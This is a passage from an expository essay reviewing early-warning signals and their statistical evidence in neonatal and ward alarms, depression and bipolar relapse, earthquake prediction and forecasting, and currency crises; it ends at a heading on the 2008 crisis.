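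Of the infants whose score was visible, 8.1% died, compared with 10.2% of the others, a difference of one death for every 48 infants. The 95% interval for the relative risk of death over time ran from 0.61 to 0.99, which only narrowly excludes no effect, and the trial's main outcome, days alive without a ventilator, did not improve significantly. The trial did not prescribe a response to a high score, so it tested the warning together with whatever staff chose to do about it.

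The score rises when an infant's heart rate becomes less variable and shows brief drops. Critical slowing down should do the opposite and raise variance. It could still be present if illness also weakened the signals with which the nervous system constantly adjusts the heart. By the formula derived earlier, halving both the strength of these pushes and the recovery rate halves the variance. But a fold isn't needed to explain why a sick infant's heart rate varies less. The score is best understood as a leading indicator that doctors found by comparing infants who became ill with infants who did not.

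### Alarms on hospital wards

Alarms for older patients also mostly combine known signs of illness, such as breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. Their accuracy varies widely. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays. The model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were right.

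More complex models don't always do better than simple ones. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores for general deterioration on the same hospital records. The best, a machine-learning model called eCART, had an AUC of 0.90. Epic's deterioration model had an AUC of 0.81, slightly lower than the 0.83 for NEWS2, a British score that a nurse can add up by hand.

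A high AUC doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a sepsis alarm called TREWS and found that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. The study did not randomize how quickly staff responded, so some of the difference may reflect which patients or wards got quick responses.

Two randomised trials provide better evidence. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced alerts to 45 wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. The alerts used only breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, yet after adjustment, patients' risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts than without them.

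*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an alarm called CONCERN, covering more than 60,000 hospital stays. The alarm detects changes in how often and when nurses record observations, because nurses check more often on patients who worry them. On wards that used it, the risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower and stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, possibly because staff acted sooner. The alarm gave doctors a warning they could use, even though a nurse's growing concern has no connection with a recovery rate.

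## Do episodes of depression announce themselves?

Most people who become depressed do so at home, with no nurse or monitor to detect the change. Researchers therefore look for warnings in short questionnaires that people answer on their phones several times a day.

The hypothesis is that mood has two stable states, one healthy and one depressed. Emotions can trigger one another. Worry, for example, lowers a person's mood, and low mood brings more worry, so depression can keep itself going. If something slowly weakens the healthy state, small upsets should take longer to wear off, so an argument at breakfast that once spoiled an hour might spoil the whole morning.

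In experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, people typically rate feelings such as cheerfulness or restlessness five times a day, about three hours apart. If feelings start to linger, the autocorrelation and variance of these ratings should rise.

### Differences between people

Van de Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination* that mood may have alternative stable states separated by tipping points. They studied 535 people from the general population and 93 depressed patients. In both groups, the emotions of people whose symptoms were about to change were more autocorrelated, more variable and more strongly correlated with one another than those of people whose symptoms stayed the same.

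The theory, however, is about change within one person. Suppose Anna's autocorrelation is always 0.5 and Ben's is always 0.2, and Anna is more prone to depression. Comparing them would link high autocorrelation to later depression, even though neither person's autocorrelation had changed. Wichers and Groot made this objection in *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression* (2016), although Wichers had worked on the 2014 study.

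The link between autocorrelation and later depression may not be reliable even in comparisons between people. *Early warning signals in psychopathology* found in two datasets that autocorrelation was related to people's current depressive symptoms, but not to an increase in them a year later. A year is a long gap for a signal that should appear close to a transition, so this result is little evidence for or against slowing within a person.

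### The patient who relapsed on day 127

Wichers and Groot reported the first case of early-warning signals rising within one person. A 57-year-old man with several past episodes of depression had taken antidepressants for eight and a half years and wanted to stop. He rated his feelings up to ten times a day for 239 days, 1,474 times in all. His dose fell from 150 milligrams to zero over eight weeks, between days 42 and 98. Neither he nor the researchers knew in advance when the reduction would begin.

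His depressive symptoms increased suddenly around day 127. Autocorrelation and variance, calculated in a moving 30-day window, had risen beforehand. The links between his mental states, such as worry and suspicion, had also become stronger and more numerous.

Hiding the schedule from the patient makes it less likely that his expectations produced the pattern, but stopping the drug might have made his feelings linger whether or not he was going to relapse. Only four 30-day windows fit before day 127 without overlapping, so the rise could also be due to chance. *Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system* points out that the original analysis did not test whether the rise in autocorrelation was significant. Data from one patient who relapsed also can't show how often the same rise occurs in patients who stay well.

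The data are public and several later papers have reanalysed them, so the evidence comes from fewer patients than the number of papers suggests. A few studies add new cases. Wichers et al., in *Early warning signals based on momentary affect dynamics*, found rising signals a month before another person's symptoms worsened. *An investigation of the potential clinical utility* followed four people in remission and reported slowing before the only relapse.

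### Twenty patients with bipolar disorder

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of both depression and mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* (Bos, Schreuder et al., 2022) followed 20 patients who had had at least two episodes in the previous year. The patients answered five questionnaires a day for about four months. Eleven of them had a total of eight depressive and seven manic transitions, defined as jumps of at least six points on a weekly symptom scale.

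Bos and colleagues looked for rising autocorrelation and standard deviation in 17 feelings and symptoms during the two weeks before each transition. They ran the same analysis on seven patients who had no transition to count false alarms. The table shows how much a warning raised the probability of a transition, averaged over all 17.

| | Without a warning signal to go on | After autocorrelation rose | After standard deviation rose |
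|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive transition | 36% | 46% | 27% |
| Manic transition | 32% | 48% | 41% |

Every transition had at least one warning before it, but this is weak evidence because testing two indicators on 17 ratings gave 34 chances to find one. In patients who had no transition, autocorrelation rose significantly in an average of 4.3 of the 17 ratings and standard deviation in 5.3, so standard deviation gave more false alarms. The absence of a warning barely changed the probability that a patient would avoid a manic transition, and it slightly lowered the probability of avoiding a depressive one.

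The averages in the table also make autocorrelation look better than it was. Bos and colleagues calculated a predictive value for each rating and then averaged these values, so a few perfect scores pull the average up. Autocorrelation rose in an average of 4.5 of the 17 ratings before depressive transitions, hardly more than the 4.3 in patients without one. If we count all the warnings together and use the same formula, a warning raises the probability of depression only from 36% to 37%, and of mania from 32% to 38%.

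The perfect scores may well be luck. Four signals, including autocorrelation in "full of ideas" and standard deviation in "worry", never appeared in the seven patients without a transition. But if every rating had the average false-alarm rate, three or four of the 34 signals would be absent from all seven by chance.

A patient would also need to know which way their mood was about to shift, since slowing should precede recovery as well as relapse. In *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down*, Schreuder, Wigman and colleagues (2022) tried to infer the direction by looking at which feelings fluctuated together and which way their distribution was skewed. The method correctly indicated worsening in the man who relapsed on day 127. It matched the later change in symptoms in 28% of 122 young adults who kept a daily diary for six months, compared with 21% expected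 by chance. The difference was not statistically significant, although it was in one of the additional analyses.

### A rise in restlessness

The most accurate warning so far for people stopping antidepressants uses the average level of a single feeling, restlessness. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, followed 41 people who had recovered from depression as they rated the statement "I feel restless" five times a day for four months.

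Smit and Snippe used a control chart, a tool that factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. It works as follows:

1. Use the first 28 days to calculate the person's usual level of restlessness and its standard deviation.
2. Express each later day's average as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the usual level.
3. Update a running score: new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × z.
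4. Give a warning when the score passes a limit, which settles at about 0.59.

One very restless day, three standard deviations above normal, adds only 0.3 to the score. If restlessness rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the score passes 0.59 on the ninth day. The chart is therefore much less sensitive to a single bad day than to a lasting change.

| | Depression returned | Stayed well |
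|---|---|---|
| Restlessness rose | 15 | 5 |
| No rise | 7 | 14 |
| Total | 22 | 19 |

The chart detected a rise in 68% of the people whose depression returned and in 26% of those who stayed well. In 14 of the 15 correct cases, the warning came before the depressive symptoms, and in ten it came at least a month before. A month could be long enough to slow or reverse a dose reduction.

These results deserve some trust because Smit and Snippe published their analysis plan in advance. They chose restlessness after a pilot study of seven patients, in which the chart gave a warning for both patients who relapsed and for none of the other five. The chart did worse in the larger study, which shows how much such a small sample can overstate a method's accuracy.

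False alarms were about as common as expected from the design. Smit and Snippe set the limit so that a person who stayed well would have a false alarm about every 318 days on average, which means roughly one such person in four would have one within three months. The relapse rate was high, at 54%, which helps explain why 75% of the warnings were right. If only 20% of patients relapsed, about 39% of the same chart's warnings would be right.

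Restlessness is a leading indicator, but its average level doesn't measure critical slowing down. The rise could be explained without a tipping point, either as an early symptom of the new episode or as an effect of stopping the drug, which also makes relapse more likely.

Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, looked for slowing itself in 37 people who were stopping antidepressants. Rising autocorrelation or variance preceded only 33% of recurrences, about half the share that the restlessness chart detected. People whose depression returned still had more than three times as many significant signals as people who stayed well, so the signals contained some information. Variance rose more in the people who relapsed, but autocorrelation did not.

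This weakens the case for slowing, because variance can rise when a feeling becomes more common. Suppose someone rates their sadness 0 on nine days out of ten and 20 on the tenth. The standard deviation is 6. If they later rate it 20 every other day, the standard deviation becomes 10, even if each bad mood passes as quickly as before. Subtracting the average doesn't remove this effect, since ratings can't fall below zero.

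### Does mood meet the assumptions?

Critics mainly argue that the theory applies only to certain transitions, and that nobody has shown that changes in mood are among them. According to Physician's Weekly, a study by Cui and colleagues identified three assumptions behind tests of these signals in mental health: a person's mood starts out settled around a stable point, the signals appear before a critical transition, and the measured feelings reflect how the underlying system is changing.

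Many of the patients with bipolar disorder were probably not in a stable state to begin with. Bos and colleagues compare them to people whose mood fluctuates strongly most of the time. Mania and depression were not clearly separate states either, because in all but two cases patients entering mania also scored above the threshold for depression.

There is also little evidence on whether people tip into depression suddenly, slide into it over weeks, or differ in how it begins, as Fried, Proppert and Rieble (2023) note in *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*. Some episodes may follow a shock such as a bereavement, which could push a person out of a healthy state that had not become less stable.

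Choosing what to measure is difficult too. In the patients with bipolar disorder, the feelings that gave a warning differed between people, and often between two transitions in the same person, so a doctor could not have relied on the first episode to choose what to watch before the second.

Even the right feeling might change too quickly for the questionnaires to track. If half of a bad mood wears off every 30 minutes, less than 2% is left at the next questionnaire three hours later. If recovery takes twice as long, about 12% is left, so autocorrelation would rise from 0.02 to about 0.12. But a two-week window with five questionnaires a day contains at most 56 pairs of neighbouring ratings from the same day. That gives a standard error of about 0.13, so a doubling of recovery time could easily go unnoticed.

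Researchers who still see promise in the signals reply that these problems may explain the failures. Bos and colleagues suggest studying patients who move from a stable, healthy mood into an episode, because a weak result in patients whose moods change constantly is little evidence about this group. They also argue that warnings may be clearest in feelings closely tied to the coming episode, such as agitation before mania. Smit and colleagues' results support the claim that at least some signals are more common before relapse.

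This defence reasonably supports the theory as a hypothesis about some patients, but it doesn't support treating the signals as an alarm that works for anyone. To test it, researchers would have to specify in advance which patients, feelings and time intervals should show slowing. Otherwise, they could explain away any missed relapse by saying they had measured the wrong thing.

### Following people before they become ill

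*Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) calls for real-time predictions of whether and when a person's mental health is likely to change. Control charts suit this task because they can assess each new rating as it arrives.

However, an ordinary chart may signal the start of depression when someone has only had a run of bad luck. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) tested charts that adjust for negative events and for the better moods people tend to have at weekends, in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*. One version compares days that include a bad event only to similar days in the baseline period. In simulations, the adjusted charts detected the onset of depression up to about two weeks earlier than the ordinary chart, without giving false alarms sooner.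 The advantage was greatest when events had a strong effect on mood.

The simulations assumed that depression raises negative feelings suddenly and by a constant amount, which is easier to detect than a slow or irregular change. Adjusting for events could also delay the warning if a series of setbacks causes the depression, because the chart would discount the effect of each one.

The WARN-D project aims to build an early-warning system for depression from a much larger group. Fried and colleagues planned to follow about 2,000 students in the Netherlands for two years, in four groups that started between November 2021 and May 2023. For the first three months, the students answer questions four times a day and wear a smartwatch that records sleep and activity. They then complete a survey every three months for the remaining 21 months. The study excludes anyone already at least moderately depressed,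 so the researchers can observe how episodes begin and take the same measurements in students who stay well.

*Optimizing the frequency of ecological momentary assessments using signal processing* uses the project's data to study how often researchers need to ask people about their mood. The results should help in designing a warning system, but the paper doesn't test one.

Students in WARN-D give daily ratings for three months when they join, so a student who becomes depressed a year after joining will have given none for the previous nine months. Researchers can test whether such students' early mood patterns predict later depression, as in the 2014 study, but not whether their mood recovered more slowly just before the episode. The project plans another three months of daily monitoring for students in the first two groups, which should capture some later episodes.

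*Trajectories of affective disorders* describes a German project that plans to ask participants about their mood and sleep every evening for two years, while their phones record movement and location. If participants keep answering, there should be daily ratings right up to the start of any episode in that time. But one rating a day can't show whether a bad mood lasts one hour or three, so the project is better placed to detect gradual changes in average mood than changes in how quickly people recover from a bad mood.

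## Why has no reliable earthquake precursor been found?

Seismologists have looked for warning signals for far longer than psychologists have, and have mostly looked for signals other than critical slowing down. People use the word "prediction" loosely for three things that seismologists keep apart:

- A prediction gives the time, place and size of one earthquake, precisely enough for anyone to check it afterwards.
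- A forecast gives a probability, such as a 1% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in a given region within a week.
- An alert goes out once a fault has already begun to break.

There is still no way to predict an earthquake, as Owen (2023) explains in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* Forecasts do work, within limits. Alerts sent after an earthquake begins also work, because electronic messages travel faster than seismic waves. A hundred kilometres from the source, the damaging waves arrive roughly 30 seconds after the break begins, so an alert sent after 10 seconds leaves about 20 seconds to take cover.

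### Haicheng and Tangshan

In the 1970s, seismologists hoped to make routine predictions within a decade, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*. An earthquake in Haicheng, China, on 4 February 1975 encouraged them. Officials had ordered an evacuation before the earthquake, which had a magnitude of 7.0 to 7.3 and destroyed or badly damaged almost 90% of the city's buildings. A little over 2,000 people died, but without the evacuation there might have been 100,000 casualties.

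*Historic Earthquakes*, a US Geological Survey page, says the evacuation order came a day before the earthquake, though other accounts say it came only about five and a half hours before. The page reports that ground level and groundwater changed and animals behaved strangely in the preceding months, but it attributes the order to a burst of small earthquakes. India Environment Portal's *Never again* reports that officials had also issued a warning on 20 December, more than six weeks too early.

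Less than 18 months later, on 28 July 1976, an earthquake destroyed the Chinese city of Tangshan and killed about 240,000 people by the official count. There was no warning, although China had spent ten years building the largest earthquake monitoring programme ever attempted. Haicheng had an unusually clear series of foreshocks (smaller earthquakes that precede a larger one nearby). Most large earthquakes don't, and as Owen notes, no known feature distinguishes a foreshock from an ordinary small earthquake until the larger one happens.

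### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield, on California's San Andreas fault, seemed a good place for a planned test of earthquake prediction. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) fitted a straight line to the dates and extended it to predict the next earthquake at the start of 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years either side. They therefore expected it before 1993.

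Bakun and Lindh left the 1934 Parkfield earthquake out of their forecast, which had come a decade too early for the pattern. They suggested that foreshocks had set it off prematurely, and their model allowed for early earthquakes but not for late ones. Fitting the same line to all six dates gives 1983, plus or minus about 17 years, so most of the forecast's precision came from leaving out one date.

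The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, after even the wider interval had ended. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (Jackson and Kagan, 2006) argues that the earthquake also differed in character from the one predicted, and that the prediction was so vague that an earthquake could have matched its general description by chance.

The experiment was still valuable because scientists had placed instruments around the fault to monitor water wells, ground strain, electric and magnetic fields and small earthquakes for precursors. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that none of these showed anything statistically significant beforehand. In 1934 and 1966, a magnitude 5.1 foreshock had struck 17 minutes before the main earthquake, but there was no such foreshock in 2004. The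 patch where the break began was probably less than 30 metres across, and it released less energy than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake would, which is about two millionths of the final total.

### Electrical signals in Greece

Since the early 1980s, a Greek group called VAN, after the physicists Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, has claimed that brief changes in natural electric currents in the ground precede earthquakes. It has issued many predictions and reported many successes.

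Critics object that the predictions were too loose. A prediction could be off by around 100 kilometres in location and 0.7 in magnitude and still count as correct, and the time limit varied. Moderate earthquakes are common in Greece, so such predictions often come true by chance. For example, if earthquakes that match the prediction strike the area every two months on average, 39% of predictions with a one-month window will come true even if the signal is meaningless.

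Mulargia and Gasperini reported in 1992 that chance could explain the VAN group's successes, and that its predictions matched earlier earthquakes better than later ones. You would expect this if the group tended to issue predictions when earthquake activity was already high. VAN's supporters disputed the critics' rules for counting successes, which they could do only because nobody had fixed the rules before the earthquakes happened.

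### Do earthquakes speed up before a large one?

Accelerating moment release is the proposed precursor closest to the theory of critical transitions. Its proponents treat a large earthquake as a critical point that a whole region approaches as stress builds up, so they expect moderate earthquakes across the region to release energy faster and faster. *An observational test of the origin of accelerating moment release* (Mignan, Bowman and King, 2006) describes a model that attributes the acceleration to the last stage of the stress build-up. The acceleration is a leading indicator, not a measure of critical slowing down, because nobody measures how fast the crust recovers from a disturbance.

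In 1998 David Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a test. They drew a circle around the site of a large earthquake and kept a running total of the square root of the energy of each earlier earthquake inside it. They then fitted a straight line and a curve to this total:

total(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m

Here t_c is the time of the large earthquake, B is negative and m is between 0 and 1, so the curve steepens towards t_c. They divided the curve's typical error by the line's and counted a ratio of 0.7 or less as acceleration. By this standard, acceleration preceded all eight Californian earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more that they examined.

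However, they had adjusted the circle for each earthquake, and apparently the starting date too, to get the lowest ratio. Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008) showed how much this matters in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*. They imitated the search with radii from 20 to 1,000 kilometres, in steps of 20, and every starting year from 1950. For an earthquake in 1992, that gives 2,100 combinations, and the search succeeds if any one of them looks like an acceleration.

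Hardebeck and colleagues then searched for the opposite pattern and found significant deceleration before all eight earthquakes. They also found both patterns before the giant Sumatra earthquake of 2004. Two magnitude 7.9 earthquakes in June 2000 fall late in a window that starts in 1980, so the total accelerates, but early in a window that starts in 2000, so it decelerates.

Next they ran the search on simulated earthquake records with no real acceleration. The real Californian record showed significantly more acceleration than simulations in which earthquakes happened at random times. But earthquakes also trigger one another, and when the simulations included this, the difference was no longer significant. Ordinary triggering and a flexible search were therefore enough to produce the apparent precursor.

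An analyst could avoid the search by setting the radius and starting date in advance, with a rule based on the expected earthquake's size. When Hardebeck and colleagues applied rules derived from Bowman's own results, none of the eight earthquakes passed. Robinson, Zhou and colleagues (2005) simulated 256 interacting faults in *Precursory accelerating seismic moment release (AMR) in a synthetic seismicity catalog*, and the accelerating curve fitted significantly in only 5 of 18 cases. A weak effect could still exist, but the published cases are not evidence for it.

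Averaging can also produce a false acceleration. In 2013 Michel Bouchon and colleagues reported that foreshocks became more frequent before many large earthquakes at tectonic plate boundaries. Felzer, Page and Michael (2015), in *Artificial seismic acceleration*, explain this with ordinary aftershocks, a few of which are larger than the earthquake that triggered them. Most aftershocks come soon after their trigger. If a researcher averages many of these pairs, aligned by the time of the larger earthquake, the smaller ones cluster just before it, even though activity didn't accelerate on any single fault.

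### Does a large earthquake begin differently from a small one?

In 1997 Robert Geller, David Jackson, Yan Kagan and Francesco Mulargia argued that earthquakes cannot be predicted. They held that any small earthquake can grow into a large one, depending on fine details of stress and strength throughout the surrounding rock, which nobody can measure. If so, a large earthquake would resemble noise-induced tipping, which needs no prior loss of stability. The tiny starting patch at Parkfield fits this view.

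The main evidence that large earthquakes may have a precursor comes from laboratory experiments. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, note that slip consistently speeds up before a fault breaks in the laboratory. This phase lasts only about a microsecond, but theory suggests that it could last much longer on an uneven natural fault.

Grace Barcheck and colleagues found that slow slip almost always came before fast slips under the Whillans Ice Plain, an Antarctic glacier (Friedlander, 2021). Dozens of those fast slips were equivalent to magnitude 7 earthquakes. The pattern is much less regular on faults in rock. Researchers have observed slow slip before some large earthquakes, but similar slip often occurs with no earthquake after it.

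Even if every earthquake began with slow slip, prediction would also require the slip to indicate how large the earthquake would be. Otherwise, the same warning would come before harmless tremors and disasters. Some laboratory results suggest that more slip precedes larger earthquakes. Bletery and Nocquet think this is plausible for natural faults but say the available data are not enough to tell.

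### A two-hour signal in satellite positions

Bletery and Nocquet made the most prominent recent claim of a precursor in the journal *Science* in 2023. Satellite positioning stations record small movements of the ground, but the expected slip is too small to see before any single earthquake. They therefore combined 3,026 records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more:

1. Calculate which way each station should move if the fault starts to slip where the earthquake will begin, and how far.
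2. Every five minutes, measure how well the station's actual movement matches, giving less weight to noisy stations.
3. Add up the results for all stations and all earthquakes.

The total fluctuated irregularly for 46 hours and then rose for about two. Its average over the last 110 minutes was 1.82 times the highest earlier 110-minute average. In the same analysis of 100,000 random periods, only 0.03% showed a rise as large and as steady.

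Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard reanalysed the data within days. Stations in the same region share some errors, for example from the atmosphere or from slight mistakes in satellite orbits, so a whole network can appear to drift together. When Bradley and Hubbard removed this shared drift, the signal disappeared.

Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this in their 2024 paper, but replied that the correction might also remove real slip. When they added an artificial slip signal to real noise from the previous day, the correction removed that signal too. But with noise from other periods, they found that the correction usually made the artificial signal easier to see, so these tests only partly support their reply.

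In a more direct test of the objection, Bletery and Nocquet shuffled the expected movements among the stations that recorded the same earthquake. If shared drift alone produced the signal, shuffling should make little difference. The ratio fell from 1.79 to a typical value of 1.23, and 6.5% of the shuffles gave a ratio at least as high as the correct arrangement did. That is some evidence for real slip, but it misses the usual 5% cut-off and is far weaker than the original result of 0.03%. Bletery and Nocquet accept that much of the signal may be shared noise.

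The signal also depends heavily on three of the 90 earthquakes, which supply 39% of the weight, and it weakens strongly without them. Bletery and Nocquet have withdrawn a related claim about an oscillation before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. A separate study of ground tilt found no slow slip there, ruling out slip equivalent to more than about magnitude 6.4.

However, the signal persisted when they added newer earthquakes. With 109 earthquakes in total, the ratio rose to 2.1, though the curve now dips in the final minutes. Bradley and Hubbard, in *Earthquake Insights*, remained unconvinced, calling the reply "a new defense of noisy data". More earthquakes should eventually settle the question, because the signal will fade if it arose by chance.

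A real signal still wouldn't provide a usable alarm. Suppose future instruments could detect it on a single fault, with a false signal in only 0.03% of the year's 4,380 two-hour periods. That would be about 1.3 false alarms a year, or roughly 130 for each real earthquake if the fault breaks once a century.

### Forecasts from aftershocks

Forecasters can use the clustering of earthquakes without knowing what is happening on the fault. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake, so the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one. Earthquakes also become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

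Suppose a magnitude 6 earthquake is expected to produce one aftershock of magnitude 5 or more in the coming week. The expected number of magnitude 7 or more is then 0.01, so the chance of one is about 1%. If earthquakes that large strike the area once in 200 years, the usual chance in any week is about 1 in 10,000. The first earthquake has therefore raised the chance about 100-fold, but there is still a 99% chance that no earthquake of magnitude 7 or more will follow that week.

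This multiplier is called the probability gain. To find out whether a new method improves on existing forecasts, researchers use prospective tests, which avoid the hindsight that misled earlier studies:

1. Before the test period, the forecaster states the expected number of earthquakes for every place, time and magnitude range.
2. The testers choose a null model, a simpler forecast that the new one has to beat.
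3. Nobody changes either forecast while earthquakes accumulate.
4. The testers compare how probable each forecast made what actually happened.

A common score is the average gain per earthquake:

G = exp{ [Σ ln(λᵢ/λ⁰ᵢ) − (Λ − Λ⁰)] / N }

N is the number of earthquakes that occurred. λᵢ and λ⁰ᵢ are the rates that the new forecast and the null model gave for the place and time of earthquake i, and Λ and Λ⁰ are the total numbers of earthquakes they forecast. The second term lowers the score of a forecast that inflates its rates. If the null model forecasts ten earthquakes and ten occur, a forecast that doubled all of the null model's rates would score 0.74, worse than the null model's 1.

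Whether a precursor appears to work can depend on the null model it is tested against. Earthquakes trigger aftershocks, so almost any signal that appears after an earthquake will seem to predict more of them. A precursor therefore has to outperform a null model that already includes triggering. Accelerating moment release, one proposed precursor, outperformed a null model of random earthquakes but not one of clustered earthquakes. Simple methods have also been hard to beat. In a five-year Californian test that began in 2006, the best forecast came from a map of where small earthquakes had already occurred.

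### Japan's advisories

Japan has moved from earthquake prediction to forecasting. For decades, its emergency plans assumed that scientists might predict a great earthquake in the Tokai region, at the eastern end of the Nankai Trough off the country's southern coast. The government dropped that assumption in 2017, and the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) now issues advisories when an unusual event raises the probability of a great earthquake.

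The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory of increased earthquake risk for the Nankai Trough on 8 August 2024, after an earthquake of magnitude 7.1. Officials asked residents to prepare for a week but not to evacuate. Some beaches closed, trains slowed down, and the prime minister cancelled a foreign trip. No great earthquake followed, but that doesn't make the advisory wrong, because it was based on a low probability. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide, only six, or about 1 in 240, had been followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of magnitude 8 or more.

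How much this raised the danger depends on the long-term probability, which is disputed. In September 2025, a government committee replaced its estimate of about 80% within 30 years with two ranges, 60% to at least 90% and 20% to 50%. The higher range is based on how far the ground rose in past earthquakes and assumes that a larger slip takes longer to build up again. Harris and Arrowsmith report that this assumption failed at Parkfield, where the fault had built up as much slip as it released in 1966 long before the next earthquake in 2004. Spread evenly over time, 90% in 30 years is about 1 in 700 per week, and 20% is about 1 in 7,000. The probability in the advisory was therefore either about 3 times or about 30 times the usual weekly level, depending on which figure is used.

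In July 2025 a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off Kamchatka in Russia, and one of magnitude 8.8 followed nine days later. A one-week advisory issued after the first would have expired two days before the second. In December, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, JMA issued its first advisory under a similar system for the coast off Hokkaido and northern Honshu. No larger earthquake followed that week.

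## Have early-warning systems foreseen financial crises?

Like seismologists, economists who try to predict financial crises have relied mostly on leading indicators and seldom on critical slowing down. In a currency crisis, a country's money suddenly loses value, or its central bank uses up its foreign reserves trying to prevent that. In a banking crisis, many banks fail or depositors rush to withdraw their savings.

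### The signals method

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed an early-warning system that treats an unusual value of a monthly indicator, such as exports, as a signal that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, explain how it works:

1. Combine each month's fall in the exchange rate and in foreign reserves into one index. A crisis is a month in which the index is more than three standard deviations above its average.
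2. Call a month "pre-crisis" if a crisis follows within 24 months, and "quiet" if none does.
3. For each of 15 indicators, try a threshold, such as the most extreme 20% of each country's own values, and count a signal whenever the indicator passes it.
4. Divide the share of quiet months that had a signal by the share of pre-crisis months that had one. This is the noise-to-signal ratio.
5. Keep the threshold with the lowest ratio.

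The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity, so a signal multiplies the odds of a crisis by the inverse of the ratio. An indicator with a ratio of 1 or more is useless as a warning. Berg and Pattillo applied the method to 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The best indicator was how far the real exchange rate, which compares a country's prices with those abroad, had moved from its trend. Its ratio was 0.25, so a signal multiplied the odds of a crisis by four.

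According to the working-paper version of Kaminsky (1997), the indicators with the best record were exports, the real exchange rate, the money supply relative to reserves, output and share prices. Output and share prices failed in Berg and Pattillo's sample, which covered different countries and a different period. Signals from output were 1.14 times as common in quiet months as before crises, and signals from share prices were 1.59 times as common.

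Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one estimate of the probability of a crisis. She added up those that were giving a signal, with more weight on those with lower noise-to-signal ratios, and checked how often a crisis had followed each total in the past.

### The Asian crisis of 1997

In July 1997 Thailand's currency collapsed, and the crisis spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Several researchers had published forecasting models before then, so Berg and Pattillo could ask how well someone using those models in late 1996 would have predicted the crisis.

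The table shows the results for Kaminsky's combined estimate of the probability of a crisis, with any estimate above 25% counted as an alarm. Each observation is one month in one country, and the data start in May 1995.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

Alarms occurred in 31 of the 122 pre-crisis months (a sensitivity of 25%) and in 52 of the 338 other months (a false-positive rate of 15%). Of all the alarms, 37% came in pre-crisis months, which made up 27% of the sample, so the alarms were only slightly better than guesswork. The 460 observations are also less evidence than they seem, because a single crisis turns many neighbouring months into pre-crisis months.

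Raising the alarm level to 50% leaves only six alarms, five of them correct. The noise-to-signal ratio improves from 0.61 to 0.07, but 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months now have no alarm. Minimising this ratio can therefore favour an alarm that almost never goes off, although Kaminsky and colleagues wanted thresholds that balance false signals against missed crises.

The combined estimate was somewhat better at showing which countries were vulnerable, explaining 28% of the variation in how the 23 countries ranked by crisis severity in 1997. However, it ranked the Philippines and Brazil highest, and placed Thailand, which had the worst crisis, 16th and Indonesia, which had the third worst, 18th.

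Two other models did worse. Frankel and Rose used annual data from more than 100 developing countries, but their model's forecasts for 1997 were not statistically significant. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's model explained 69% of the variation in how badly 20 countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to 1997, even its best version explained only 5%. Tornell published a revised model in 1998 that fitted both crises well, but he already knew what had happened in Asia. Berg and Pattillo point out that the revised model succeeded where the original failed because of a few apparently small changes.

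Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries and found that the Asian crises, like earlier ones elsewhere, struck economies already in distress. She rejected the defence of the models that the Asian crises were of a new kind, which nobody could have forecast from earlier ones. If she is right, novelty is a weaker explanation for the low estimated probability of a crisis in Thailand, which stayed below 17% throughout 1996.

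### Which countries suffered most in 2008?

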